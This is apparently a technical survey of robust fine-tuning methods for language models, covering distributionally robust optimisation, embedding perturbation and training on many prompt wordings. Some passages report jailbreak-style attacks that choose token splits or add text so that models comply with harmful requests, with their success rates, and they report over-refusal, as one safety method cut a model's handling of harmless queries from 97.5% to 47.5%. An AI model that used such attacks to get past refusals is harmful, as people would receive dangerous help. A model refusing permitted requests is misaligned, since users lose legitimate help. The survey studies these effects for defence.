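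Searching over all distributions in the ball looks hopeless, but attaching a price to movement splits the problem into a separate search for each example. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use the identity

$$\max_{Q:\, W_c(Q, P_n) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \left\{ \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(z_i) \right\}, \qquad \phi_\gamma(z_i) = \max_{z} \{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_i)\},$$

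where $P_n$ is the training distribution and $\gamma$ is the price. Setting an infinite cost for changing the answer keeps every example answer as it was, so only the prompts move.

Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty $\gamma$ instead of the radius. Each training step takes an example, changes its input by gradient ascent to increase $\ell - \gamma c$, and updates the model on the changed example. If $\gamma$ is large enough relative to the curvature of the loss, the inner problem has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds quickly. This requires a loss that is smooth in the input, and such a large $\gamma$ allows only moderate robustness. For networks built from ReLU units, whose response has a sharp corner, finding the worst input is NP-hard in general.

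### A penalty on steep losses

For a small ball, the worst case has a simple form. Let the cost be the squared distance, and write $\rho = r^2$, so that $r$ limits the root-mean-square movement. Let $g_i$ be the length of the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to its input. Over a short distance $s$ in the steepest direction, the loss rises by about $g_i s$ and the movement costs $\gamma s^2$. The best distance is $s = g_i/(2\gamma)$, for a net gain of $g_i^2/(4\gamma)$. Averaging these gains and choosing the best price gives

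$$\max_{Q:\, W_c(Q, P_n) \le r^2} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + r \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

A small Wasserstein ball approximately penalises how steeply the loss changes around each example, whereas a small chi-squared ball penalises differences in loss between examples. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) prove the Wasserstein approximation for a broad class of smooth losses in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*. They also prove that it is exact for linear classifiers with the logistic loss when the transport cost is the distance itself, and the penalty is then the ball's radius times the norm of the coefficients. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that, with a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the robust loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss, apart from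 a small remainder.

Most adversarial training limits how far each example can move instead of giving all examples a shared budget. Gao and colleagues show that this is also a Wasserstein problem, with the distance defined by the largest movement rather than an average across examples. Suppose two examples have gradient lengths of 1 and 3, and $r = 0.1$. The shared budget moves them by 0.045 and 0.134, which adds 0.22 to the average loss. Separate limits move both by 0.1 and add 0.20. The shared budget adds more because it allows more movement where the model is most sensitive.

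### Why text needs a continuous stand-in

A word cannot be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can. Replacing "some" with "all" is a small edit that can reverse the right answer, whereas a complete rewording may leave it unchanged. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that nobody knows how to replace words in a way that reliably preserves the correct label without human checking.

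These methods perturb the vectors that the model computes from its input. A language model converts each token into a vector called an embedding, then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which produces new vectors called hidden states. Embeddings and hidden states can change by any amount, and the loss has a gradient with respect to them.

The perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to any text. In one of their tests, Zhu and colleagues limit the perturbation's norm to around 1% of the norm of the whole embedding sequence. For a 100-token prompt whose embeddings all have similar norms, this is about a tenth of the norm of one embedding. Replacing a single token with an unrelated one would typically move the sequence about 14 times as far, if the two embeddings are roughly perpendicular. Perturbations this small therefore include hardly any real rewordings. Only experiments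 can show whether training on them helps with actual paraphrases.

### The inner loop and the training step

Let $X$ be the embeddings of a prompt and $\delta$ the perturbation. The usual algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows:

1. Start with $\delta$ at zero or at a small random value.
2. Compute the loss at $X + \delta$ and its gradient $g$ with respect to $\delta$.
3. Take a step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\, g/\|g\|$.
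4. If $\delta$ is now longer than the limit $\epsilon$, shrink it to length $\epsilon$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a total of $K$ times.
6. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the model's weights to reduce the loss at $X + \delta$.

For example, suppose $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = (0.6, 0)$, and we take a step of length 1 along the second coordinate. The step leads to $(0.6, 1)$, which has length 1.17, so the projection shrinks it to $(0.51, 0.86)$.

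Each inner step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so the method needs a lot of computation. However, the same backward pass can also produce the gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. Earlier methods already used this, and Zhu and colleagues build on them. FreeLB averages these gradients over the $K$ steps and then updates the weights once, so the model learns from $K$ perturbed versions of each example instead of only the last.

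On image tasks, adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. FreeLB instead raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Zhu and colleagues also measured local robustness in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They used 2,000 PGD steps to find how much a small perturbation to each test example could raise the loss. In the table, the first number is the median increase, in ten-thousandths, and the second is the model's ordinary score on the task.

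| Training | Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 / 86.7 | 6.1 / 69.9 | 102 / 91.7 |
| PGD | 4.7 / 87.4 | 128.2 / 70.8 | 57 / 91.2 |
| FreeLB | 3.0 / 89.2 | 1.4 / 71.4 | 36 / 91.2 |

FreeLB made the loss flatter around the inputs in all three tasks, but flatness was less closely related to accuracy than the theory suggests. On the grammar task, PGD made the model about 20 times more sensitive to perturbations yet improved its score. On the paraphrase task, both methods reduced sensitivity while the score fell slightly.

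Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, keep the ordinary loss on unperturbed inputs and add a penalty for unstable predictions:

$$\lambda_s \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, p_i^\delta) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_i^\delta \,\|\, p_i) \Big],$$

where $p_i$ and $p_i^\delta$ are the model's predicted probabilities with and without the perturbation removed, respectively, and $\lambda_s$ sets the strength. The inner loop looks for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, so the penalty does not depend on the label. If a label is wrong, FreeLB trains the model to give the wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood, while this penalty only asks for the same prediction everywhere in it.

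SMART also limits how far the model's predictions move at each update, and its main results come from using both techniques together. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, and from 84.1% to 87.7% on MRPC, which has 3,700 training examples. On a task with 393,000 examples, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6%. The larger gains on the small datasets are consistent with Jiang and colleagues' aim of preventing overfitting.

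These are classification results from 2019, and methods that need less compute can sometimes match FreeLB. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry for judging logical arguments that combined FreeLB with DRO. The entry scored 57.53, the same as a version that replaced FreeLB with a KL penalty on inconsistent predictions. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model because of the extra training time.

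### Random noise as a cheap alternative

Vicinal risk minimisation perturbs the input at random instead of searching for a bad perturbation. This removes the inner loop, but a random change raises the loss much less on average than a worst-case one. Suppose a linear model with a coefficient of 2 has an error of 1 on an example, so its squared error is also 1. Moving the input by 0.1 in the worse direction raises the squared error to 1.44, while choosing the direction at random raises it to 1.04 on average.

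Hanselle and colleagues derive the corresponding penalties for linear regression with coefficients $\beta$. Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds a penalty of $\sigma^2\|\beta\|^2$, regardless of the model's errors. Training against the worst case in a small Wasserstein ball of radius $\varrho$ adds about $2\varrho\|\beta\|$ times the average absolute error. The worst-case penalty is therefore stronger when the model fits the data badly, including when the labels are wrong.

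The contrast grows with the number of dimensions because a random direction gets closer to perpendicular to the gradient. For a prompt of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, a random perturbation's component along the gradient is typically about 1/640 of the perturbation's length.

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced random noise to instruction fine-tuning. For a sequence of $L$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, it draws each noise entry uniformly between −1 and 1, then multiplies it by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$. This scaling keeps the norm of the noise at about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$ regardless of sequence length, or about 2.9 for $\alpha = 5$. The rest of training is unchanged.

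They compared answers from fine-tuned Llama 2 7B models with those of an older OpenAI model, using GPT-4 as the judge. With the Alpaca training set, noise raised the win rate from 29.8% to 64.7%. On three other datasets it added 7.5 to 9.3 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. The gains were smaller with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. LoRA freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its weights. With QLoRA, and with ChatGPT as the judge, the best noise level raised the Alpaca win rate from 26.7% to 31.4%.

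These results show less overfitting rather than robustness to a shift. The noisy model had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and it copied less of the training answers' wording. It also wrote longer answers, which this kind of judge tends to rate higher. Jain and colleagues argue that length alone cannot explain the gain. They did not test reworded prompts.

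*Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applies NEFTune to extracting names and amounts from financial text. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise to selected layers and reports that this often improves on fine-tuning without noise, although the effect varies with the task and the model.

### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

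Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, directly target sensitivity to wording. They tested their method on RobustAlpaca, the benchmark from *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. The benchmark has 100 queries, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and human annotators checked.

They first looked at where bad paraphrases lie in Llama-2-13B-chat's hidden state for the last token, halfway through the network. The further the worst paraphrase was from the original query, the more the quality of the answer tended to fall, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The distance from the original to its worst paraphrase was also larger than the average distance between paraphrases. That comparison is less convincing, because GPT-4's paraphrases may resemble each other more than they resemble a human's query.

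This led to Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), which perturbs the hidden states after one chosen layer. Ordinary latent adversarial training limits the size of the perturbation and maximises the loss. LAP instead limits the change in loss and maximises the size:

$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon,$$

where $J_0$ is the loss on the example answer without the perturbation and $J_\delta$ the loss with it. The constraint is meant to preserve the meaning of the query, on the assumption that a faithful paraphrase leaves the example answer about as probable as before. It is an imperfect test, since a different question can have the same answer.

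Shrinking $\delta$ to a fixed length cannot enforce a limit on the loss, so the inner loop uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, an adjustable price for breaking the constraint. It alternates between two updates:

1. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and change $\delta$ to reduce $-\|\delta\| + \lambda\,(|J_\delta - J_0| - \epsilon)$.
2. Hold $\delta$ fixed and add a multiple of $\lambda\,(J_\delta - J_0 - \epsilon)$ to $\log \lambda$.

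Suppose the original loss is 1.20 and $\epsilon = 0.05$. If the perturbed loss is 1.22, the penalty weight falls and the perturbation can grow more freely. If the perturbed loss reaches 1.30, the penalty weight rises until reducing the loss matters more than lengthening the perturbation. The outer step then holds $\delta$ fixed and trains the model to lower $J_\delta$.

LAP therefore trains the model on large displacements that do little harm, in the hope that real paraphrases lie in similar directions. Despite its adversarial name, it is not a min-max problem in the loss. In practice, the perturbation kept growing throughout the inner loop, and its size was nearly the same for $\epsilon$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. The number of inner steps may therefore have limited its size more than the constraint did.

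LAP applies this procedure to a random share of the training examples and ordinary SFT to the rest. In an ablation, removing the ordinary SFT lowered Llama-3-8B's average win rate from 17.9% to 11.4%.

### What the paraphrase results show

Fu and Barez had GPT-4o-mini compare each model's answers with GPT-4's answer to the original query. The worst-paraphrase win rate is the lowest result for each query, averaged over queries. The table lists this figure first and the average over paraphrases second, both in percent. The Llama-2-13B results use only 40 of the queries.

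| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1.44 / 15.39 | 0.01 / 12.62 | 0.04 / 13.24 |
| Added paraphrases | 1.77 / 13.75 | 1.64 / 12.38 | 2.50 / 13.34 |
| Consistency between paraphrases | 3.09 / 11.64 | 1.00 / 10.50 | 1.36 / 12.99 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.04 / 14.98 | 1.38 / 12.06 | 2.50 / 13.81 |
| LAP | 1.99 / 15.48 | 1.59 / 14.05 | 4.01 / 14.08 |

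LAP's worst-paraphrase score was higher than standard fine-tuning's on all three models, but the differences are tiny. One query changes the score by 1 point in a test of 100 queries and by 2.5 points in a test of 40. The gain on Llama-3-8B is about half a query, and the 4-point gain on Llama-2-13B is less than two queries. If a 2% score means winning on two queries out of 100, its standard error is about 1.4 points. The standard error of a 4% score on 40 queries is about 3 points. These results don't establish that LAP beats latent adversarial training, or that the consistency method, which trains on real paraphrases, beats LAP on Llama-3-8B.

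The ablation in the same paper gives a more direct idea of the noise. LAP on Llama-3-8B has a worst-paraphrase win rate of 4.98% in the ablation and 1.99% in the main comparison. That gap is larger than any difference between training methods in the Llama-3-8B column.

The measure is also hard to interpret because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1. If each answer had a 15% chance of winning regardless of wording, the worst of ten would almost always lose, so a score near zero does not prove that wording caused the failures. Generating several answers to each paraphrase, or always choosing the most probable token, would better separate the effect of wording from that of random sampling.

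Average win rates are steadier, and LAP had the highest of any training method on every model, beating standard fine-tuning by 0.1, 1.4 and 0.8 points. The gap was larger after both versions of Llama-3-8B went through DPO, when the average was 31.5% with LAP and 24.6% without it. Their worst-paraphrase rates were still almost the same, at 5.1% and 4.8%, so LAP may improve answers in general more than it protects against bad wordings. Average scores on six standard benchmarks changed by less than a point with LAP.

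### Combining perturbations with reweighting

One method can both perturb inputs and reweight examples, because the two techniques address different parts of the objective. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* introduces WARDEN, a safety training method that does both. WARDEN first perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests to make a harmful reply more likely. It then computes the loss on each perturbed request and combines the losses with KL weights.

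The temperature of these weights is $\lambda + \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps it above zero. The researchers compared three ways of setting $\lambda$ on Mistral-7B, starting from a safety method with an average attack success rate of 44.1%. The rate fell to 20.6% when $\lambda$ was recomputed for every batch from a fixed radius, and to 36.9% when $\lambda$ was learned gradually. With a constant $\lambda$, it was 53.6% in one setting, worse than with no reweighting. This is consistent with how KL weights at a constant temperature tend to even out as losses shrink. The radius also needed tuning, since attack success was lowest at about 0.1 and rose for larger values.

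WARDEN sometimes made models much worse at handling harmless queries. On Mistral-7B, the share of 40 harmless queries that the model handled properly fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr-7B, the same version of WARDEN reduced attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the harmless-query score fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will look safer on attack tests. WARDEN's weights also apply only to perturbed versions of requests in the training data, so they offer no guarantee against substantially different kinds of attack.

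## Training on many wordings of the same request

Developers can prepare a model for new wordings by writing them out and training on them, which is more direct than perturbing the model's internal vectors. Training on written rewordings needs no inner loop, but it covers only the kinds of rewording that somebody thought to include.

### How much wording matters

Two prompts with the same meaning can produce answers of very different quality. Sadrieh cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompts that varied only in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. On RobustAlpaca, the benchmark Fu and Barez used, the gap between the best and worst wordings was 45 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, and the worst wordings scored only 9.4%. Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to wording, as the standard deviation across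 wordings was slightly higher for this model than for the 7B version (0.156 against 0.133).

*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading commercial model, lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models when the test changed individual words or added context. Paraphrases by a language model lowered scores less than changes to the surface form of the text did, and sometimes raised them for open-weight models.

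### Penalising different outputs

The simplest remedy is to pair each example answer with several wordings of its prompt and keep the usual loss. Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL) adds a penalty when two wordings lead to different predictions. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, define the loss as

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{original}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{variant}} + \lambda_3\, \text{JS}(p, p'),$$

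where the first two terms are the negative log-likelihoods of the answer under the two wordings, and $p$ and $p'$ are the model's predicted token probabilities. The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both predictions with their average $m = (p + p')/2$:

$$\text{JS}(p, p') = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, m).$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under the other, and "no" is the only alternative, the divergence is 0.10. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are the same, even if both are wrong, so the loss also needs the likelihood terms.

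When the two answers have the same length, PPCL computes the divergence at each token and takes the mean. When the lengths differ, it first averages the probabilities over all tokens of each answer and then computes the divergence between the averages. Averaging discards the order of the tokens. If the model favours "A" and then "B" for one wording, and "B" and then "A" for the other, the averages can be identical and the penalty zero.

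Qiang and colleagues tested PPCL on requests to voice assistants, where the model has to name the user's intent and label details such as times and dates. They replaced words with synonyms or similar-sounding words, or paraphrased the whole request. The table shows how much of the resulting drop in performance each method recovered for LLaMA-7B, averaged over the three kinds of change.

| Terms added to standard fine-tuning | Extra examples | Intent | Details |
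|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency penalty | 3,000–6,000 | 9% | 15% |
| Likelihood on variants | 3,000–6,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Likelihood on variants | 50,000 | 58% | 59% |
| Both (PPCL) | 3,000–6,000 | 59% | 69% |

Most of the recovery came from training on the variants, although the penalty added 13 and 20 points at the same data size. The test used the same kinds of change as the training data, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar rewordings. Some variants may also have changed the meaning of the request. In one pair, the user asks for an "alarm" at ten o'clock in one version and a "reminder" in the other, and the researchers counted it as an error when the model put the reminder in the calendar. Enforcing consistency on such a pair teaches the model to ignore the difference between an alarm and a reminder.

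### Aligning internal representations

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) introduced a method called CoIN, which compares hidden states instead of outputs. It pulls together the states for two wordings of the same example and pushes apart those for different examples. If $s^+$ is the cosine similarity between two wordings of one example, and $s_j^-$ its similarity to a different example $j$, the additional loss is

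$$L_{\text{CoIN}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, the loss is 0.24 if two wordings of a request have a similarity of 0.9 and the original has a similarity of 0.8 to each of two different examples. If all three similarities were 0.9, the loss would be 1.10. One of the two different examples uses the same template as the original, so the model cannot reduce the loss by grouping prompts that merely look alike. The paper reports better robustness to changes in the characters, words and sentences of instructions, and to paraphrases that preserve their meaning.

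### A comparison on unseen tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik compared these approaches under the same conditions. They fine-tuned four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, using up to 10,240 examples from each. The 11 test datasets covered tasks absent from training, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or choosing a sensible ending to a story. Each test dataset had 5 to 15 templates. They trained all the weights of the two small models and used LoRA for the two 8B models.

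Besides PPCL and CoIN, the experiments included three ways of arranging several templates per dataset. The first shuffled all examples and templates together. The second put every wording of an example in the same batch. The third used one template per batch and repeated the same examples under the other templates in separate batches. The table gives the overlap with the correct answer, averaged over templates and for the worst template.

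| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| All wordings in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One template per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
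| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

Using one template per batch raised the worst-template score of Llama3.2-1B from 0.210 to 0.363, and that of Qwen3-0.6B from 0.308 to 0.449. Some of the gain came from longer training, since more templates mean more steps. When Sadrieh and Štefánik trained on a single template for five passes instead of one, the worst-template scores rose to 0.242 and 0.354.

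On Llama3.1-8B, every method except CoIN lowered the worst-template score. The researchers suggest that standard fine-tuning already worked well on this model, leaving little room for improvement. The model's validation scores also rose mainly in the first 1,000 steps, so further training on varied prompts could do little to improve them.

Simple arrangements of the data generally matched or beat the more complex methods, PPCL and CoIN, except on Qwen3-8B, where CoIN had the highest average. Every method left a gap between the scores of the best and worst templates. Averaged over the four models, this gap ranged from about 40% of the average score with all wordings in one batch to about 57% with standard fine-tuning.

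The gains also depend on the scoring method. Sadrieh and Štefánik repeated the evaluation by giving each model a list of possible answers and checking which one it assigned the highest probability. With one template per batch, worst-template accuracy rose only from 40.3% to 41.8% on Llama3.2-1B and stayed at about 43% on Qwen3-0.6B. Much of the improvement in the main test may have come from writing answers in the expected form under every template, rather than from choosing the right answer more often. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer the main test because users need the model to write the answer, and because the generated text can change even when the ranking stays the same.

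Worked examples in the prompt are an alternative to training. With four examples, Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning had a worst-template score of 0.469, better than standard fine-tuning but below the 0.485 from shuffled templates. The examples came from the test tasks, which favoured this approach. They also make every request longer.

### Conflicting gradients

To explain the differences between the arrangements, Sadrieh and Štefánik computed a separate gradient for each template. The gradients broadly agreed, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54. But for 57% of the trained weights in Llama3.2-1B and 64% in Llama3.1-8B, at least two templates had gradients with opposite signs. Averaging the gradients cancelled 18–20% of their size. The gradients conflicted most in the early layers, which depend most on the exact words of the prompt.

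Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that putting all wordings in one batch forces the model to reconcile competing updates. The scores support this only in part. Compared with using one template per batch, mixing wordings gave a slightly higher worst-template score on three of the four models. On the small models, it gave a lower best-template score (0.608 against 0.634 on Llama3.2-1B). Filling a batch with wordings of the same few examples also reduces the variety of examples, which could hurt performance even if the wordings do not conflict. The researchers do not report how much updates conflict between different examples under a single template, so it is unclear whether the conflict between wordings is unusual.

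An intervention provides better evidence. In a thesis that extends the study, Sadrieh changes how training combines the gradients. A method called Prompt-TIES works as follows:

1. For each template, keep the largest entries of the gradient and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight of the model, add up the remaining entries across templates and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries that have this sign.

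Suppose three templates give gradients of 3, 2 and −4 for one weight, and all three survive the first step. Their ordinary average is 0.33, while Prompt-TIES averages only the 3 and the 2 and uses 2.5. When Sadrieh trained all the weights, Prompt-TIES and a variant that drops entries at random nearly halved the variance across wordings of the same example, with little loss of overall accuracy. The other training methods did not reduce this variance reliably. Prompt-TIES takes more memory, because training has to hold a separate gradient for each template.

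### Why the additional losses did not transfer

PPCL and CoIN improved the quantities they train on, but this did not carry over to the test. For CoIN, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar two wordings of the same example were than two different examples. At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, the difference was 0.74–0.79, against at most 0.063 for any other method. At the end of the prompt, where the model starts generating its answer, CoIN's advantage nearly vanished on the Qwen models. On Llama3.2-1B, the difference there was 0.21 for CoIN, lower than the 0.26 for one template per batch.

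A likely reason is that CoIN applies the loss at the last token of the answer, when the model has already read the answer. CoIN also chooses contrasting examples with different answers, so the model can separate the examples by their answers without learning that two prompts mean the same thing.

PPCL made outputs more consistent across templates on familiar tasks. On Llama3.2-1B, the divergence was 0.011 with PPCL, 0.015 with one template per batch and 0.047 with standard fine-tuning. On the unseen tasks, PPCL had the highest divergence, at 0.040, and standard fine-tuning had the lowest, at 0.033. But standard fine-tuning had by far the lowest worst-template score on this model, so consistent output probabilities do not guarantee good answers.

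These results cover one method of each type, mostly on short answers. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the weight of the PPCL penalty only on the two small models and took CoIN's settings from the original paper, so better tuning might narrow the gaps.

A model can also repair a damaged instruction before following it. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training that aligns the hidden states of original and damaged instructions. On average across three classification tasks, alignment reduced the performance drop by 34%, correction by the unmodified model by 42%, and repeated correction by a model fine-tuned for the purpose by 59%. Alignment worked better than the unmodified model's corrections for replaced words, but worse for spelling errors. Correction requires additional model calls, although a developer can reuse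 a corrected instruction for all requests that share it.

### Which tokens the loss counts

Standard fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the answer. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give separate weights to the prompt and the answer:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \Big( \lambda_p \sum_{\text{prompt}} \log q_t + \lambda_r \sum_{\text{answer}} \log q_t \Big),$$

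where $N$ is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. The usual loss has $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. They trained five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights, then measured sensitivity to spelling errors, rewording and changes of format.

The usual loss gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. This is weak evidence against it, because any one of the 35 combinations would come first less than once in 15 pairings, on average, by chance. The overall pattern is more informative, because lower answer weights consistently reduced sensitivity and the usual loss made Llama-3-8B more sensitive than the base model on all three datasets. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a moderate answer weight as the best compromise between sensitivity and benchmark scores. The best combination for each pairing raised average benchmark scores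 by 6.55% relative to the usual loss, but they chose it using those same benchmarks, which inflates the gain.

### Different token splits of the same text

Any paraphrase may change the meaning. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) avoids this risk by changing only how the text is split into tokens. A tokenizer normally splits text in one standard way, but its vocabulary allows many others. The word "river" can be a single token or the two tokens "riv" and "er". In one sentence, this split alone raised the model's loss on the following text by 4.02, the largest effect among 526 splits. The median effect was 0.11.

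Wolf and colleagues prove that randomly splitting the prompt leaves the best possible training result unchanged. If $t$ is a random split of the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ keeps its standard split, the expected loss is

$$H(y \mid x) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid t))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(\text{standard split of } y \mid y, t)\big].$$

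The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given the prompt, which no model can remove. The second is zero if the model assigns the true probabilities to answers under every split. The third is zero if the model always writes in standard tokens. The lowest possible loss is therefore $H(y \mid x)$, as in ordinary training, because the split depends only on the prompt's text and neither adds nor removes information about the answer. The best solution also stays the same if training uses the worst split of each prompt instead of a random one.

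Splitting the *answer* randomly raises the minimum loss, because the model must also predict the split. Four equally likely splits would add $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The model also learns to write in unusual tokens. For paraphrases, the result holds only if the new wording leaves the probabilities of all answers unchanged.

In theory, robustness to token splits need not reduce accuracy. Wolf and colleagues tested this by training a model to match a frozen copy of itself. The copy receives the standard split, and the trained model receives eight random splits of the same prompt. The loss is the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities across an answer generated by the copy. Each update uses only the standard split and the two random splits with the largest divergence. The training prompts mix ordinary instructions with harmful requests that the original model refuses.

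### Robustness gained and accuracy lost

The main test used an attack that chooses token splits to make a model comply with harmful requests. Training reduced the attack's success rate from 40.0% to 2.0% on OLMo-2-7B, from 32.0% to 0.5% on Llama-3.2-3B, and from 38.5% to 9.5% on Gemma-3-4B. Training on harmless prompts alone reduced it only to 31.5% on OLMo, so the model did not extend its refusals to unusual splits without training on harmful requests.

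The table shows the change in benchmark scores, in percentage points. "Internal states" refers to a version that matches hidden states instead of output probabilities. On the two smaller models, it was as effective against the attack as output matching.

| Model and training | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, standard split only | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
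| OLMo, output matching | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo, SFT on random splits | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| Llama, output matching | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama, internal states | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| Gemma, output matching | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma, internal states | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

On OLMo, training the model to imitate itself on standard splits reduced accuracy about as much as output matching did, so robustness itself seems to account for little of the loss from output matching. SFT on example answers with random splits was equally effective against the attack but reduced accuracy much more. Both forms of matching made the smaller models much worse at following instructions.

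Robustness carried over to some other changes in the prompt. After eight random character substitutions, the original OLMo answered 19.5% of harmful requests unsafely, and output matching reduced this to zero. But output matching made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to an attack that adds text to the prompt, though it made Llama less vulnerable. The attack's success rate on OLMo rose from 65.5% to 81.6%.

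Using more splits of each prompt did not make up for having fewer prompts. When Wolf and colleagues trained Llama by output matching with one eighth of the prompts and eight times as many splits of each, attack success on sampled answers was 20.6%, compared with 2.2% for the full set. With the same reduced set but the original eight splits per prompt, it was 6.0%. The extra splits also reduced the relative weight of the standard split in the loss, which may partly explain the higher attack success.

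### Four robust losses compared

Concentrating on the worst splits had no detectable effect on robustness. On OLMo, averaging over all the splits gave an attack success rate of 2.0%, while selecting the worst two gave between 1.0% and 3.0% in three runs. Selecting the worst two mainly saved computation, reducing the backward passes per prompt from nine to three.

Wolf and colleagues also compared four ways of weighting the splits on Llama-3.2-3B: CVaR over the two largest losses, the Rockafellar–Uryasev form of CVaR with a threshold that carries over between steps, KL weights (which they call entropic), and chi-squared weights. For each prompt, they adjusted the KL and chi-squared weights to be as uneven as those of the two-loss CVaR. All figures except those in the last row are percentages.

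| Measure | Before training | CVaR, largest two | Rockafellar–Uryasev | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of token-split attack | 32.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Success of added-text attack | 41.0 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 22.0 |
| Success of character-edit attack | 48.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18.5 |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| General knowledge | 57.5 | 55.1 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
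| Mathematics | 75.9 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| Instruction following | 69.3 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Backward passes per prompt | – | 3 | 3 on average | 9 | 9 |

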